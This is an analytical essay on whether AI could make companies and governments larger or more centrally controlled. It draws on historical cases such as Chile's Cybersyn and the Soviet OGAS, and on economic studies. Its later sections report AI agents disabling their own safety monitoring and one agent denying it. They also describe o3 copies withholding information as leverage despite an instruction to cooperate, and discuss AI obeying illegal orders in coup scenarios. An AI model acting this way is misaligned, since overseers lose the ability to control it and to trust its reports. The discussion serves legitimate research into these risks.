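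Firms that hired AI specialists also increased their sales, market share and employment, according to *Hiring Boost* (2020), Columbia Business School's summary of an early version of *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues. This fits the prediction that AI makes firms larger, but the growth seems to have come mainly from new products, so it is weak evidence that AI slowed the rise of coordination costs.

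Both sets of data also mostly or entirely predate the AI agents that companies now use. In the 2010s, firms that invested in AI typically hired specialists to build systems that predicted demand or recognized images. Such a system could calculate how much a manager should order, but it couldn't read a year of her emails or question her about a bad month.

More recent reports suggest that companies are still removing managers. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites the consulting firm Korn Ferry, which found that about 41% of employees said their companies had cut management layers in the previous year. The figure does not show how many of these cuts were related to AI, since companies also remove managers to save money.

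### Why layers might disappear slowly

Theory suggests that AI could help managers a lot before a firm can remove a layer of management. If every manager directs ten people, a firm with 10,000 workers needs four layers of managers. To need only three, each manager would have to direct about 22 people, more than twice as many.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a firm removes layers after adopting AI but can still direct as many workers, its average span of control must be wider. The proof isn't evidence that firms do become flatter. It also assumes that the firm can redesign its hierarchy, but many firms might keep the old structure for years because nobody wants to abolish a colleague's job.

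Spans might not widen steadily, either. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, which predicts wider spans up to a limit, cites a 2026 model by Xu and colleagues in which spans narrow before they widen. An early study could therefore find little change, or even narrower spans, and miss a large effect that comes later.

### Is a flatter firm more centralized?

American companies were losing layers of management long before they adopted AI. Rajan and Wulf (2003), in *The Flattening Firm*, found that the number of positions reporting directly to the chief executive had risen significantly since 1986, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads had fallen. The division heads who moved closer to the top received higher pay and stronger long-term incentives. Rajan and Wulf took this as a sign that these managers had real authority and that companies had done more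 than change the organization chart.

Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat* says this made the firms neither more nor less centralized, or "maybe both." A chief executive with more direct contact with the divisions can intervene in them more easily. But one with twice as many direct reports has half as much time for each, and may have to let them decide more.

Whether decisions move to the center depends largely on why managers can direct more people. Software may have made them better at supervising, which can bring more decisions to the center, or it may have helped employees organize themselves, which can move decisions away from it.

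*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* tries to distinguish between these explanations by studying software that teams use to plan and share work. Companies that adopted the software hired fewer managers per non-manager, became more decentralized, and listed fewer skills in job ads for managers. The study concludes that the software reduced the need for supervision rather than making managers better at supervising.

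AI could have a different effect because it can do more than help colleagues share a schedule. Imagine two chains that each have 100 cafés under ten regional managers. After adopting AI, both remove the regional layer, so each head of operations has 100 direct reports instead of ten. In one chain, the café managers gain authority because they use AI to set their own menus and prices. In the other, they lose authority because a model at headquarters sets the menus and prices, and they carry out its decisions.

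Neither Ewens and Giroud nor Babina and colleagues could tell these two chains apart, because they counted layers and job levels. A researcher would need to ask who sets prices before and after a company adopts AI, as the interviewers in the ERP study asked plant managers about hiring and investment. The researcher would also need to ask how often headquarters overrules the café managers.

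## Organizations staffed by copies of one AI

The owner of a café chain who sets every menu and price still depends on her managers to carry out her decisions. One may report hours that nobody worked, and another may blame the weather for a bad month. If copies of one AI did the managers' jobs and all pursued her goals, she would have far less reason to check on them. She could also own many more cafés without losing track of them.

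### Why loyal workers could mean larger companies

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) applied this reasoning to the whole economy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people.

The argument starts with the advantages of size. A large company spreads fixed costs, such as designing a product, over more sales. A network becomes more useful as more people join it. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging. Suppose one company makes all of a country's fan motors, at a cost of $20 each, and another buys the motors and makes all the fans, at no further cost. At a price of p dollars, people buy (100 − p) thousand fans. The table shows the result if each company sets its most profitable price.

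| | Two monopolies | One merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a motor | $60 | $20 (internal) |
| Price of a fan | $80 | $60 |
| Fans sold | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Total profit | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |

The separate companies each add a markup, which pushes the price above the level that would earn them the most together. The merged company charges its fan division only what a motor costs to make, so its customers pay less and it sells twice as many fans.

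Companies nevertheless stop growing at some point. Dai attributes this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of people, largely because people want different things. Employees hide information that could hurt their careers, managers pay for audits, and applicants spend years earning credentials because employers cannot simply take their word. If all the workers were AGIs trying to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would almost disappear. One copy could ask another a question and expect an honest answer. Dai sees no reason, in terms of efficiency, why copies of one AGI should not run everything.

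A government could do the same with a country. Dai thought it plausible that some states would nationalize their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and then outcompete states that refused.

Parts of the argument predate the post. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom points out that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe. Carl Shulman had also described organizations of copied human minds. Dai thinks those could not grow as large as organizations of AGI copies, because the best mind for each job would come from a different person with different values. Copies of an AGI could specialize and probably still share the same aims.

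### The gain that does not come from wages

This gain is separate from the saving on wages. A company might rent AI workers for a tenth of a salary from ten suppliers, each of which trained its workers to favor its own products. The company would spend less on wages, but it would still have to audit every purchase. Another company might pay as much for AI workers as for people, yet grow much larger because it could trust them.

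How much larger an organization staffed by copies of one AI could grow depends on why orders go wrong. By Williamson's arithmetic, if each of five layers preserves 90% of the original intention, about 59% survives. Suppose six of the ten points lost at each layer come from subordinates pursuing their own aims and four come from misunderstandings. Perfect loyalty would then raise the surviving share to 82%. If only two points come from conflicting aims, perfect loyalty would raise it to 66%. Cheaper workers would leave it at 59% in either case.

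Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suspected that misunderstandings were a bigger problem than conflicting aims. He told Dai that when he had worked in large companies, his aims didn't conflict with the company's, but its plan was too big and complicated for him to understand easily. Copies of an AI could have the same trouble. A copy that had spent a month in a factory would know things that the copy in the sales office did not, and passing on everything would take time even if neither had anything to hide.

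Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. A company can run each division as if it were independent, while the chief executive looks only for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. If the divisions were loyal, merging them this way would have little downside, even if nobody understood the whole plan. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the bigger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" and had not explained why.

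A company staffed by copies of one AI could be enormous, but its head would make few of the decisions. She would still control it centrally, because she could override any division and expect it to obey. How often she did so would depend on how much information she could process.

### Specialists and shared mistakes

The argument also assumes that one AI would do all the work. Shah thought that if companies instead used many specialized systems, each trained for one task, those systems would probably have conflicts of interest. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect competition to favor a single AGI. But specialized systems might do their jobs so much better that companies would accept some conflict between them. A varied staff may also come up with more ideas than a staff of copies.

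Copies make the same mistakes, too. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers and a forger has a trick that fools one officer in twenty. If the officers are different people and he tries it on all of them, he gets about five loans, which the bank may be able to absorb. If they are copies of one AI, the trick will probably work on hardly any of them or on nearly all, and the bank might not survive a hundred bad loans.

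A country would need a lead in AI to dominate others in this way. If ten countries had equally good AGI, each could put its economy under copies of one system, and none would gain an advantage over the rest. But the people of each country would then live under one centrally controlled organization, so equal access between countries would not spread power within them.

### Whether anyone would stop it

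Shah expected competition law to keep companies from becoming too powerful, as it does now, and worried more about governments. Dai replied that countries limit the size of companies partly because giant monopolies are inefficient, and that if AGI made them efficient, a country that broke them up would fall behind. He also thought American law might not forbid a merger between monopolies in different industries, since they do not compete. Neither he nor Shah claimed to know the law well.

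They disagreed most about how strongly competition would push countries to become more efficient. Shah pointed out that inefficient countries do not disappear without a war, so nothing like natural selection forces governments to copy the most efficient one. Dai thought that the desire for military power and prestige would be enough to make them do so. He recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He added that this was also a reason to be cautious about predictions based on theory, including his own.

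The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts part of this prediction in *All Watched Over* (2026). AI systems are becoming larger and more expensive, and he worries that power could by default become concentrated in a few organizations or in the AI itself. But he thinks people and legislators can still choose to give up some efficiency to protect individual freedom. He opposes putting any single party in charge, including a well-meaning AI, and argues that the United States has survived because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents.

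Barak's essay is mainly about what people should choose, while Dai asks which choices they could keep under competition. Dai grants that voters in some countries might resist centralization, but expects those countries to lose influence if their economies fall far behind. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much efficiency a country would lose by dividing power among several organizations, which nobody has measured.

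### Officials who use their judgment

Government officials follow orders, but they also use their own discretion. A tax inspector decides which mistakes to overlook, and a police officer can let a driver go with a warning. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines what could happen if AI took over this discretion.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state far more power to watch and control people, or by strengthening private groups so much that the state could no longer govern them.

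Earlier research on public administration recommended letting AI decide alone only in simple, repetitive cases. An AGI, however, could do an official's whole job. A human administrator might supervise many such "artificial bureaucrats" and approve or reject their recommendations.

Bullock and colleagues expect this to make some decisions fairer. The American tax agency audits many poor families who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for its rule-based software to handle. These audits fall especially hard on Black single mothers. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and also work through the complicated returns of the rich.

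But discretion also softens laws that would be harsh if officials enforced them every time. In 2022 Tesla recalled driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections, behavior it had learned from human drivers. Police usually tolerate this in people, and Bullock and colleagues write that enforcing the rule perfectly against human drivers would seem draconian. No state could afford to post an officer at every stop sign, but it could have an AI watch every traffic camera. Bullock and colleagues see one possible benefit in strict enforcement, since it might push legislators to repeal bad laws.

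### Officials who can refuse

Discretion also lets an official refuse an order altogether. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and others, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers whose cooperation even dictators have needed, and that a leader could make this AI loyal only to himself.

Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 20 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is about 36%. If the officials are copies of one AI, their answers will be much more alike. If that AI is willing to obey, the order will almost certainly succeed. An AI trained firmly to refuse would be a better safeguard than the human officials, because the leader could not turn to a more willing copy.

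A model that usually refuses illegal requests is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If it refuses a request nine times out of ten, a leader who asks ten fresh copies has about a 65% chance that at least one will agree. Human officials who refuse can warn their colleagues or call a reporter, but a copy may not know that others have refused.

Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since many people will want government systems to follow the law. But leaders have legitimate authority, and they have reasons to push for obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president has AI systems throughout the executive branch put his directives first, with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but he still replaces human staff with AI. In another, an army rushes to deploy robots during a crisis without settling whether they should obey the law or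 the head of state when the two conflict.

Writing better rules would be difficult. In a constitutional crisis, courts and presidents may disagree about what is legal, and an AI may not know enough to judge whether an order is lawful. People may also be reluctant to let a military robot overrule its commander. Proposed remedies include training AI to obey the law and making sure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

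Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. This would bring back some of the differences among staff that Dai considers a drawback. A government that followed the advice might have worse coordination but a better chance that some of its systems would refuse.

### Whether copies cooperate

Dai's argument requires that copies with the same goal work well together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a simple game. Each of ten copies of one model held different pieces of information and had two tasks that required pieces the others held. The copies could ask for a piece, send one or submit a finished task. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept it. A public list showed which copy held each piece, and every copy had the same instruction to cooperate and maximize the group's total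 revenue.

A program that always asked, always helped and submitted immediately completed about 204 tasks over 20 rounds. The researchers compared eight models from 2025 with this maximum. They also ran two variations to find out why copies fell short. In one, the software sent all the requests, so the results depended mainly on whether copies helped one another. In the other, the software answered all the requests, so the results depended on whether copies could manage their own tasks. The table shows results for five of the models as a percentage of the maximum.

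| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Copies of OpenAI's o3 could do the work but often would not help one another. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, although nothing in the game rewarded bargaining. One copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The weaker o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3 in the normal game, and across all eight models, general ability did not predict how well a model did.

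Yadav and colleagues then gave copies a bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece they shared. o3's output almost tripled, to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the best procedure roughly doubled GPT-5 mini's output. A company staffed by copies of o3 would have needed these ordinary management tools much as a company staffed by people does.

Dai assumed workers that really share their owner's aims, so the game does not refute him. But copying a model is not enough to produce such workers, since many copies of o3 behaved like rival traders despite having the same training and the same instruction. The results for Gemini and Claude are more favorable to Dai. Their copies almost always helped when another copy asked, and most of the points they still lost came from handling their own tasks imperfectly.

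### Larger teams of agents

Willing agents can still work badly together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts study failures in seven multi-agent systems, the same ones whose high failure rates Imas and colleagues cite. The experts identified 14 kinds of failure, many of which came from how people had organized the agents rather than from the model's limited ability. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that such failures often resemble those of human teams, but can be more common.

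The systems in that study used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date. In later experiments, adding agents still helped with some work and harmed other work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which they could divide into separate parts, but up to 70% worse on a planning task set in Minecraft. Teams added little when one agent could already solve more than about 45% of the problems.

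Work that agents must do in order limits a team however many agents it has. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and n agents share the rest equally, the job gets done faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s at 10%, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred agents 9.2 times as fast. No team, however large, could finish more than ten times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of language models run into this kind of limit and also use considerably more tokens. The law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, so real teams can be slower than it predicts.

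In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), larger teams generally did better on a set of research tasks, but with one model, a team of three beat a team of five. The cost per task rose with every increase in team size. When Yadav and colleagues expanded their teams from 10 to 20 copies, efficiency per agent fell. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), teams have particular trouble when many agents change the same thing, such as a shared codebase.

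Some of these problems depend on the team's structure. In the comparison of 260 combinations, errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a central agent coordinated them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports that teams scale better if agents have specialized roles, limited communication and a coordinator who combines their work. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book about software projects, in which he warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

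So AI teams seem to need something like management even when their members have no careers to protect. That supports Shah's view that some coordination costs don't come from conflicting aims. It also suggests that a center may help catch errors, which would make large AI organizations more centralized than the "divisions" model implies. But teams of seven or twenty agents are far smaller than the workforce Dai had in mind, and tests in which agents run a whole business come closer to it.

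### Much more code, a few more releases

Software companies, which already produce far more code with AI, show what happens when people remain part of the process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting every generation of tools, including agents that work by themselves.

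| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 1.3 times as many |

The gain shrinks at each stage, from writing code to releasing a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work still needed to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. For example, if the two contribute equally to a stage at first, doubling the AI's output while human effort stays the same raises the stage's output by only 21%, and even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

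They also found more new apps on the market but no increase in the total use of new apps. The additional apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The study mostly covers public code, so it may miss gains inside large companies. It also measures individual developers, so it cannot show whether any company grew.

Governments can get stuck in the same way. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on this, so it responded slowly and inconsistently.

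A company could remove the bottleneck by letting AI review and release its own work, so that nobody has to read 17 times as much code. Whether this is wise depends on how far the owner can trust the AI. If she can't trust it enough, her staff's reading time limits how far the company can grow, as reading time limited the Venetian merchant with too many ledgers.

### Agents that turned off their monitors

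Recent evidence on trust is mixed at best. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring while doing coding jobs inside the company. One of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Better instructions might help if the agents were overzealous, and so loyal but careless, but might only teach them what to hide if they tended to evade monitoring. An owner who learned of such a case would have trouble telling which explanation was right, particularly if the agent denied what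 it had done.

A few cases of agents turning off their monitoring do not show that agents are usually disloyal, and a company can catch human employees switching off alarms too. But rare failures add up in a large organization. If agents turned off their monitoring in one job out of 100,000, a company running ten million jobs a day would have 100 cases daily.

Human employees who cheat usually want different things, so an owner can often set them against one another. An auditor, for example, has little to gain from helping a thief. But if copies of one AI shared an aim that their owner did not, the auditor and the thief would have the same reason to deceive her. Dai expects the lack of conflict among copies to make such a company efficient, but in this case it would hurt the owner, who would face one large principal-agent problem instead of thousands of small ones.

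A staff of copies that had proved trustworthy might not stay that way, because a new version of a model can behave differently. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends retesting any agent after an update. Most companies replace their employees gradually, so experienced people can watch the new ones, but a company staffed by copies could replace everyone at once.

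## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Subordinates' own aims limit what an organization can do, and copies of one AI could ease that limit. Each earlier technology eased a different limit, such as the time clerks needed to count people or the effort of reconciling two factories' records. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that the technology itself made institutions larger or more centrally controlled.

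| Case | Limit it eased | Capability | Who gained control | What else it needed | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and bookkeeping | Memory and distance | Lasting, comparable records | Scribes, officials, absent owners | Schools, common headings, honest reports | Weak: growth may have come first |
| Punched cards | Time to count and sort | Sorting people by any recorded fact | Central offices | Censuses, identity numbers, clerks | Fair for a few offices, weak for size |
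| Enterprise software | Reconciling sites' records | One shared record | Plant managers with ERP, headquarters with intranets | Common formats | Fair for who decides, mixed for size |
| Joined government records | Separate files on one person | Searches across agencies | Police and other agencies | Identity numbers, field staff, permissive laws | Fair for arrests, weak for control over local officials |
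| Models that read everything | People needed to read | Answering questions about any text | Whoever has both messages and model | Access to messages, people to act on results | Small tests and cost estimates |
| Local knowledge at headquarters | Know-how only branches have | Learning from branches' records | Headquarters in theory, perhaps junior staff in practice | Recorded decisions, cooperative managers | Theory, with weak and mixed data |
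| Copies of one AI | Subordinates' private aims | Obedient copies | Whoever directs the AI | Dependable loyalty, legal permission | Theory, with mixed early tests |

Strong evidence would come from comparing many similar institutions that differed only in whether they had the technology. The survey of factories with ERP and the study of China's Golden Shield come closest, but the first measured who made decisions and the second measured how many people the police arrested.

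### Who can look things up

In both ERP software and the Xinjiang police platform, many offices add to one shared record. ERP seems to have given plant managers more say because they could look up information and act on it. Officials in Xinjiang, by contrast, mostly entered data and received names to investigate.

The owner of a shared record influences who makes decisions by choosing who may search it and who may act on the results. Walmart let its suppliers see how their own products were selling, which moved some decisions out of the company. A café chain could give every manager a model trained on all the cafés' records, or reserve the model for headquarters.

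### Growth that came first

Some institutions grew first and bought more technology afterward, as American life insurers did with punched cards and French exporters did with IT. Finding a technology in large institutions is therefore poor evidence that it made them large.

Researchers who study AI will have the same problem. The largest companies and governments have the most data and money, so they would probably use more AI even if it had no effect on their size.

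### Laws, numbers and clerks

Most of these technologies mattered only once other things were in place. The American government had no use for a punched-card file of wages until Congress had created pensions, workers had identification numbers and employers sent in reports. Laws could also change how a technology was used even when the machines stayed the same, as when Congress suspended the confidentiality of census data during the Second World War.

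Trained staff were another condition. Early scripts took so long to learn that few people could write, and Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit residents. AI could need fewer trained staff than the older technologies because it can do much of its own clerical work. A company that wants a model to read its old invoices doesn't first have to train clerks to retype them. The company still needs the right to use the records and somebody to act on the results, so AI may spread faster than ERP did but still depend on the other conditions.

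### The institutions that are missing

The historical cases mostly involve institutions that became large or powerful, which is partly why historians studied their records and machines. Choosing cases this way can make a useless technology look essential. Suppose 100 of 200 ministries buy a new filing system, and over the next decade ten of the buyers and ten of the others double in size. A historian who studied only the ten buyers that grew could conclude that the filing system was essential to their growth, even though ministries without it grew just as often.

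Some of the evidence avoids this problem. The ERP survey included firms without ERP, and the Seshat database includes polities that stayed small. The Dutch East India Company is a useful check because it grew very large without full double-entry bookkeeping. But a fair test of the whole analogy would take every technology that people expected to strengthen the center and count how many did. That count would include two computer projects from the 1960s and 1970s.

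### Chile's Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and began to nationalize industry. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 other firms, and it was struggling to run them. The governing parties divided management jobs equally among themselves, and workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from another party. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how the British management theorist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team responded with Cybersyn, a network meant to connect the nationalized factories to a computer in Santiago.

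Engineers chose about five figures for each factory, such as its use of raw materials or the share of workers absent. Each day the factory would send these figures to Santiago by telex, a network for exchanging typed messages. A program compared them with their normal range and recent trend. If a figure looked wrong, the factory's manager would hear first and have a set time to fix the problem. If he failed, the operators would alert the committee for his industry, and later the state development agency. Senior officials would discuss the hardest problems in an operations room with seven chairs and a ring of screens.

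This design could have let the center process much more information. If 100 factories each send five figures a day and 2% of the figures fall outside their range, officials have to look at ten figures a day instead of 500.

People disagreed about whom the system would empower. Allende wanted it to decentralize decisions and involve workers, but he had also said his government would always favor a centralized economy. One Chilean magazine called the system Beer's "big brother", and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar ones.

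Little of Chile's Project Cybersyn worked as planned. By May 1973 it covered 26.7% of the nationalized industries. The operations room never went into regular use, and an economic simulator remained an experiment. Engineers were supposed to model each factory together with its workers, but they often ignored the workers and dealt with management. Medina concludes that the new tools entrenched many of the old management practices.

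The government did use the telex network. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day, and one official credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers. Afterward, the president's office received a daily economic report based on data a few days old. Such statistics had previously taken six months to collect. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that during a second strike, in August 1973, the network helped officials find trucks and open roads but could not stop people from attacking the vehicles. The armed forces overthrew Allende the next month.

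The coup came less than two years after Beer arrived, so nobody knows what a finished Cybersyn would have done. The project is therefore a weak counterexample to the idea that better information centralizes control, and better evidence that designers cannot determine who will benefit from a system. Beer wanted factory managers to have the first chance to fix a problem, but the head of the Chilean programmers recalled that his office sent the daily results to the development agency without telling the managers.

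### The Soviet computer network

Soviet planners had much more time. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that self-teaching computers might be managing whole groups of Soviet industries by 1970. He thought this would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage," according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015).

The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov took the boldest version of the idea to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on October 1, 1970. His network, OGAS, would have linked computers across the economy. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that the state would still have relied on plans rather than market prices, but computer models would have sped up planning. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) calls OGAS an alternative and successor to the failed economic reforms of 1965.

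The ministries that ran each industry opposed the plan for a network to integrate the Soviet economy. So did the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee, which feared losing influence, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*. Although the party had approved the network, each ministry used the money and machines to build its own system, incompatible with the others, and to protect its power.

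The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote, found that after two decades only 8.4% of about 44,000 industrial enterprises had computerized management systems. About a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had them, so large enterprises were again ahead. Most enterprises that had the systems used them for accounting.

Poor equipment was partly to blame, since the most common mainframes broke down about once a week. But by the mid-1980s users had stopped naming hardware as their main problem, and the study gives more weight to incentives. A factory manager protected himself by requesting more materials than he needed and hiding how much he could produce. With a computer, he would have had to falsify the data consistently, and could less easily blame a miscalculation if caught. Honest reporting didn't necessarily help either.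 A radio factory in Barnaul gave its ministry accurate computer reports, and the ministry kept cutting the factory's requests.

The rest of the economy could also cancel out one factory's progress. A television plant in L'vov installed a system that needed supplies to arrive on a schedule calculated in minutes. The state planned deliveries only to within three or four months, so the plant lost almost as much working time as before.

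Meanwhile, according to Nautilus, paperwork grew from about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. The increase may partly reflect a change in what counted as a document. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) describes how cybernetics, the science of control and communication behind these plans, began as a hope for reform and ended up reaffirming the party's centralized style of management. The economy was highly centralized before the computers came and remained so, but the computers did not give Moscow the detailed control that their promoters had promised.

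A language model could have removed some of the obstacles. If each document were 500 tokens long, GPT-6 Luna could read all 800 billion for about $40 million a year. It could probably match files that the ministries kept in different formats. But the ministries would still have had reasons to withhold their files, and the factory managers to lie in them.

Two famous failures cannot show how often such projects fail, and both took place in economies with serious problems. But the Soviet program had two decades and billions of rubles, so a lack of time or money is a less convincing explanation for its failure than for Chile's.

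### Six capabilities

The cases suggest six AI capabilities that could make institutions larger or more centralized. The table ranks them by how much they could affect central control, not size.

| Rank | Capability | Historical counterpart | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out orders without private aims | Appointing loyal managers, as Allende's coalition tried to do | Copying one trustworthy worker |
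| 2 | Auditing every transaction | Trial balances, French tax collectors' journals | Checking each entry against outside records |
| 3 | Reading free text at population scale | The Stasi's officers and informers | Answering new questions about everyone's words |
| 4 | Capturing tacit knowledge | The baking rules at Mrs. Fields | Learning from examples that nobody has turned into rules |
| 5 | Planning for many interdependent units | Cybersyn, OGAS | Using written reports and revising plans within minutes |
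| 6 | Joining inconsistent records | Social Security numbers, ERP formats | Matching records that share no number or format |

We can rank these capabilities by how many more decisions each would let an institution's center make or overrule if the institution stayed the same size. A capability that mainly lets the institution add branches ranks low, even if it is very valuable.

### Why obedience comes first

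Cybersyn and the Soviet program had plans for collecting information, but people who handled it withheld or distorted it to serve their own aims. Staff without private aims would not have done this. They would also not refuse an illegal order, so a president could gain far more control over a government without adding any officials.

Obedience is of little use to a leader who doesn't know what to order, but a leader with obedient staff can tell them to find out and report honestly. A leader who has only good information cannot make disloyal staff loyal by ordering them to be. This is the main reason to rank obedience above the five capabilities that mostly supply or process information.

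Dai expects obedience to make institutions much larger as well, so it is hardly a pure case of control. Obedience is also the least certain of the six. Copies of o3 bargained with one another despite an instruction to cooperate, and OpenAI's agents switched off their monitors. The ranking compares what each capability would do if it existed, so it doesn't reflect that companies can already buy models that read text well.

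### Auditing and reading

If staff do have private aims, the center's next best option is to audit everything they do. Suppose an official steals in 20 separate transactions. An auditor who checks a random 2% of transactions will miss all 20 about two times in three. Software that checks every transaction and recognizes each theft half the time will miss all 20 about once in a million, if its errors are independent. The real chance would be higher, because software that misses one theft will probably miss others done the same way, but the official would still be much more likely to be caught than under random checks.

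China has tried this on its own officials, with a system that cross-referenced data on the work and personal lives of millions of government workers. Chen reports in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials, although only 30 counties and cities used it. Officials resisted it, as Soviet managers had resisted computers that would expose their figures.

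The resistance did not end the effort. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that the party's top anti-corruption body is stepping up its use of AI. In The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, a local official says there are too many tenders for people to look at every project. In Zhejiang province, AI flagged suspicious tenders, and investigators found that an administrator of state assets had taken bribes from bidders.

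Less corruption benefits the public, but complete auditing also gives power to whoever decides which violations to pursue. If 40% of officials have broken some rule and the center punishes 1% of all officials each year, it can choose those who have displeased it, which gives the other 39% a reason to avoid displeasing it.

Reading everyone's messages ranks just below auditing because people can stop writing what they think, while a thief still has to move the money. It ranks above the remaining three because it does little to help an organization grow, apart from reducing the need for supervisors.

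### Knowledge, plans and records

If an AI model captured a branch's tacit knowledge, headquarters would lose one of its best reasons for leaving decisions to the branch. But the same model could give branches the knowledge that headquarters has, as Goldfarb argues. A chain that can copy its best manager's judgment into 500 new shops will grow whether headquarters or the branches make the decisions. The effect on size is therefore easier to predict than the effect on control.

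Planning for interdependent units is harder to rank. There are about 968 million potential trading pairs among 44,000 enterprises, and an organization that could plan for more of these links could contain more units. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, greater processing capacity also favors central ownership, which supports ranking planning higher. It ranks fifth because a plan depends on honest reports and on people following it, and because a center can coordinate units without making their decisions. Cybersyn, for example, was designed to leave a factory alone until its figures showed a problem.

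Of these cases, joining inconsistent records has the clearest effect on size. A common format already spares a growing company from reconciling its factories' records pair by pair. A model that could match records without a common format might also spare the company from converting them. In the factory survey, this kind of sharing was associated with more autonomy for plant managers.

The order should be different for a government's control over its citizens. Residents cannot search police records the way plant managers can search their company's shared record. Joined records would then rank third, just behind auditing, because people can avoid writing down their opinions more easily than they can avoid having an address, a phone or a bank account. The Xinjiang platform seems to have needed little more than joined records and simple rules.

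## Testing AI systems for these capabilities

Most AI benchmarks score a model on one task or one employee's job. These scores cannot show how any of the six capabilities just ranked would affect an institution's size, because a model can speed up every clerk's work without making a large organization easier to run.

### Measuring how output changes with size

Suppose researchers build imaginary organizations with 10 and 1,000 members and measure how much useful work each member produces. The table shows the results without AI, with an AI that only speeds up tasks, and with one that mainly makes it easier to coordinate.

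| Members | No AI | Faster tasks | Easier coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| Elasticity | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.03 |

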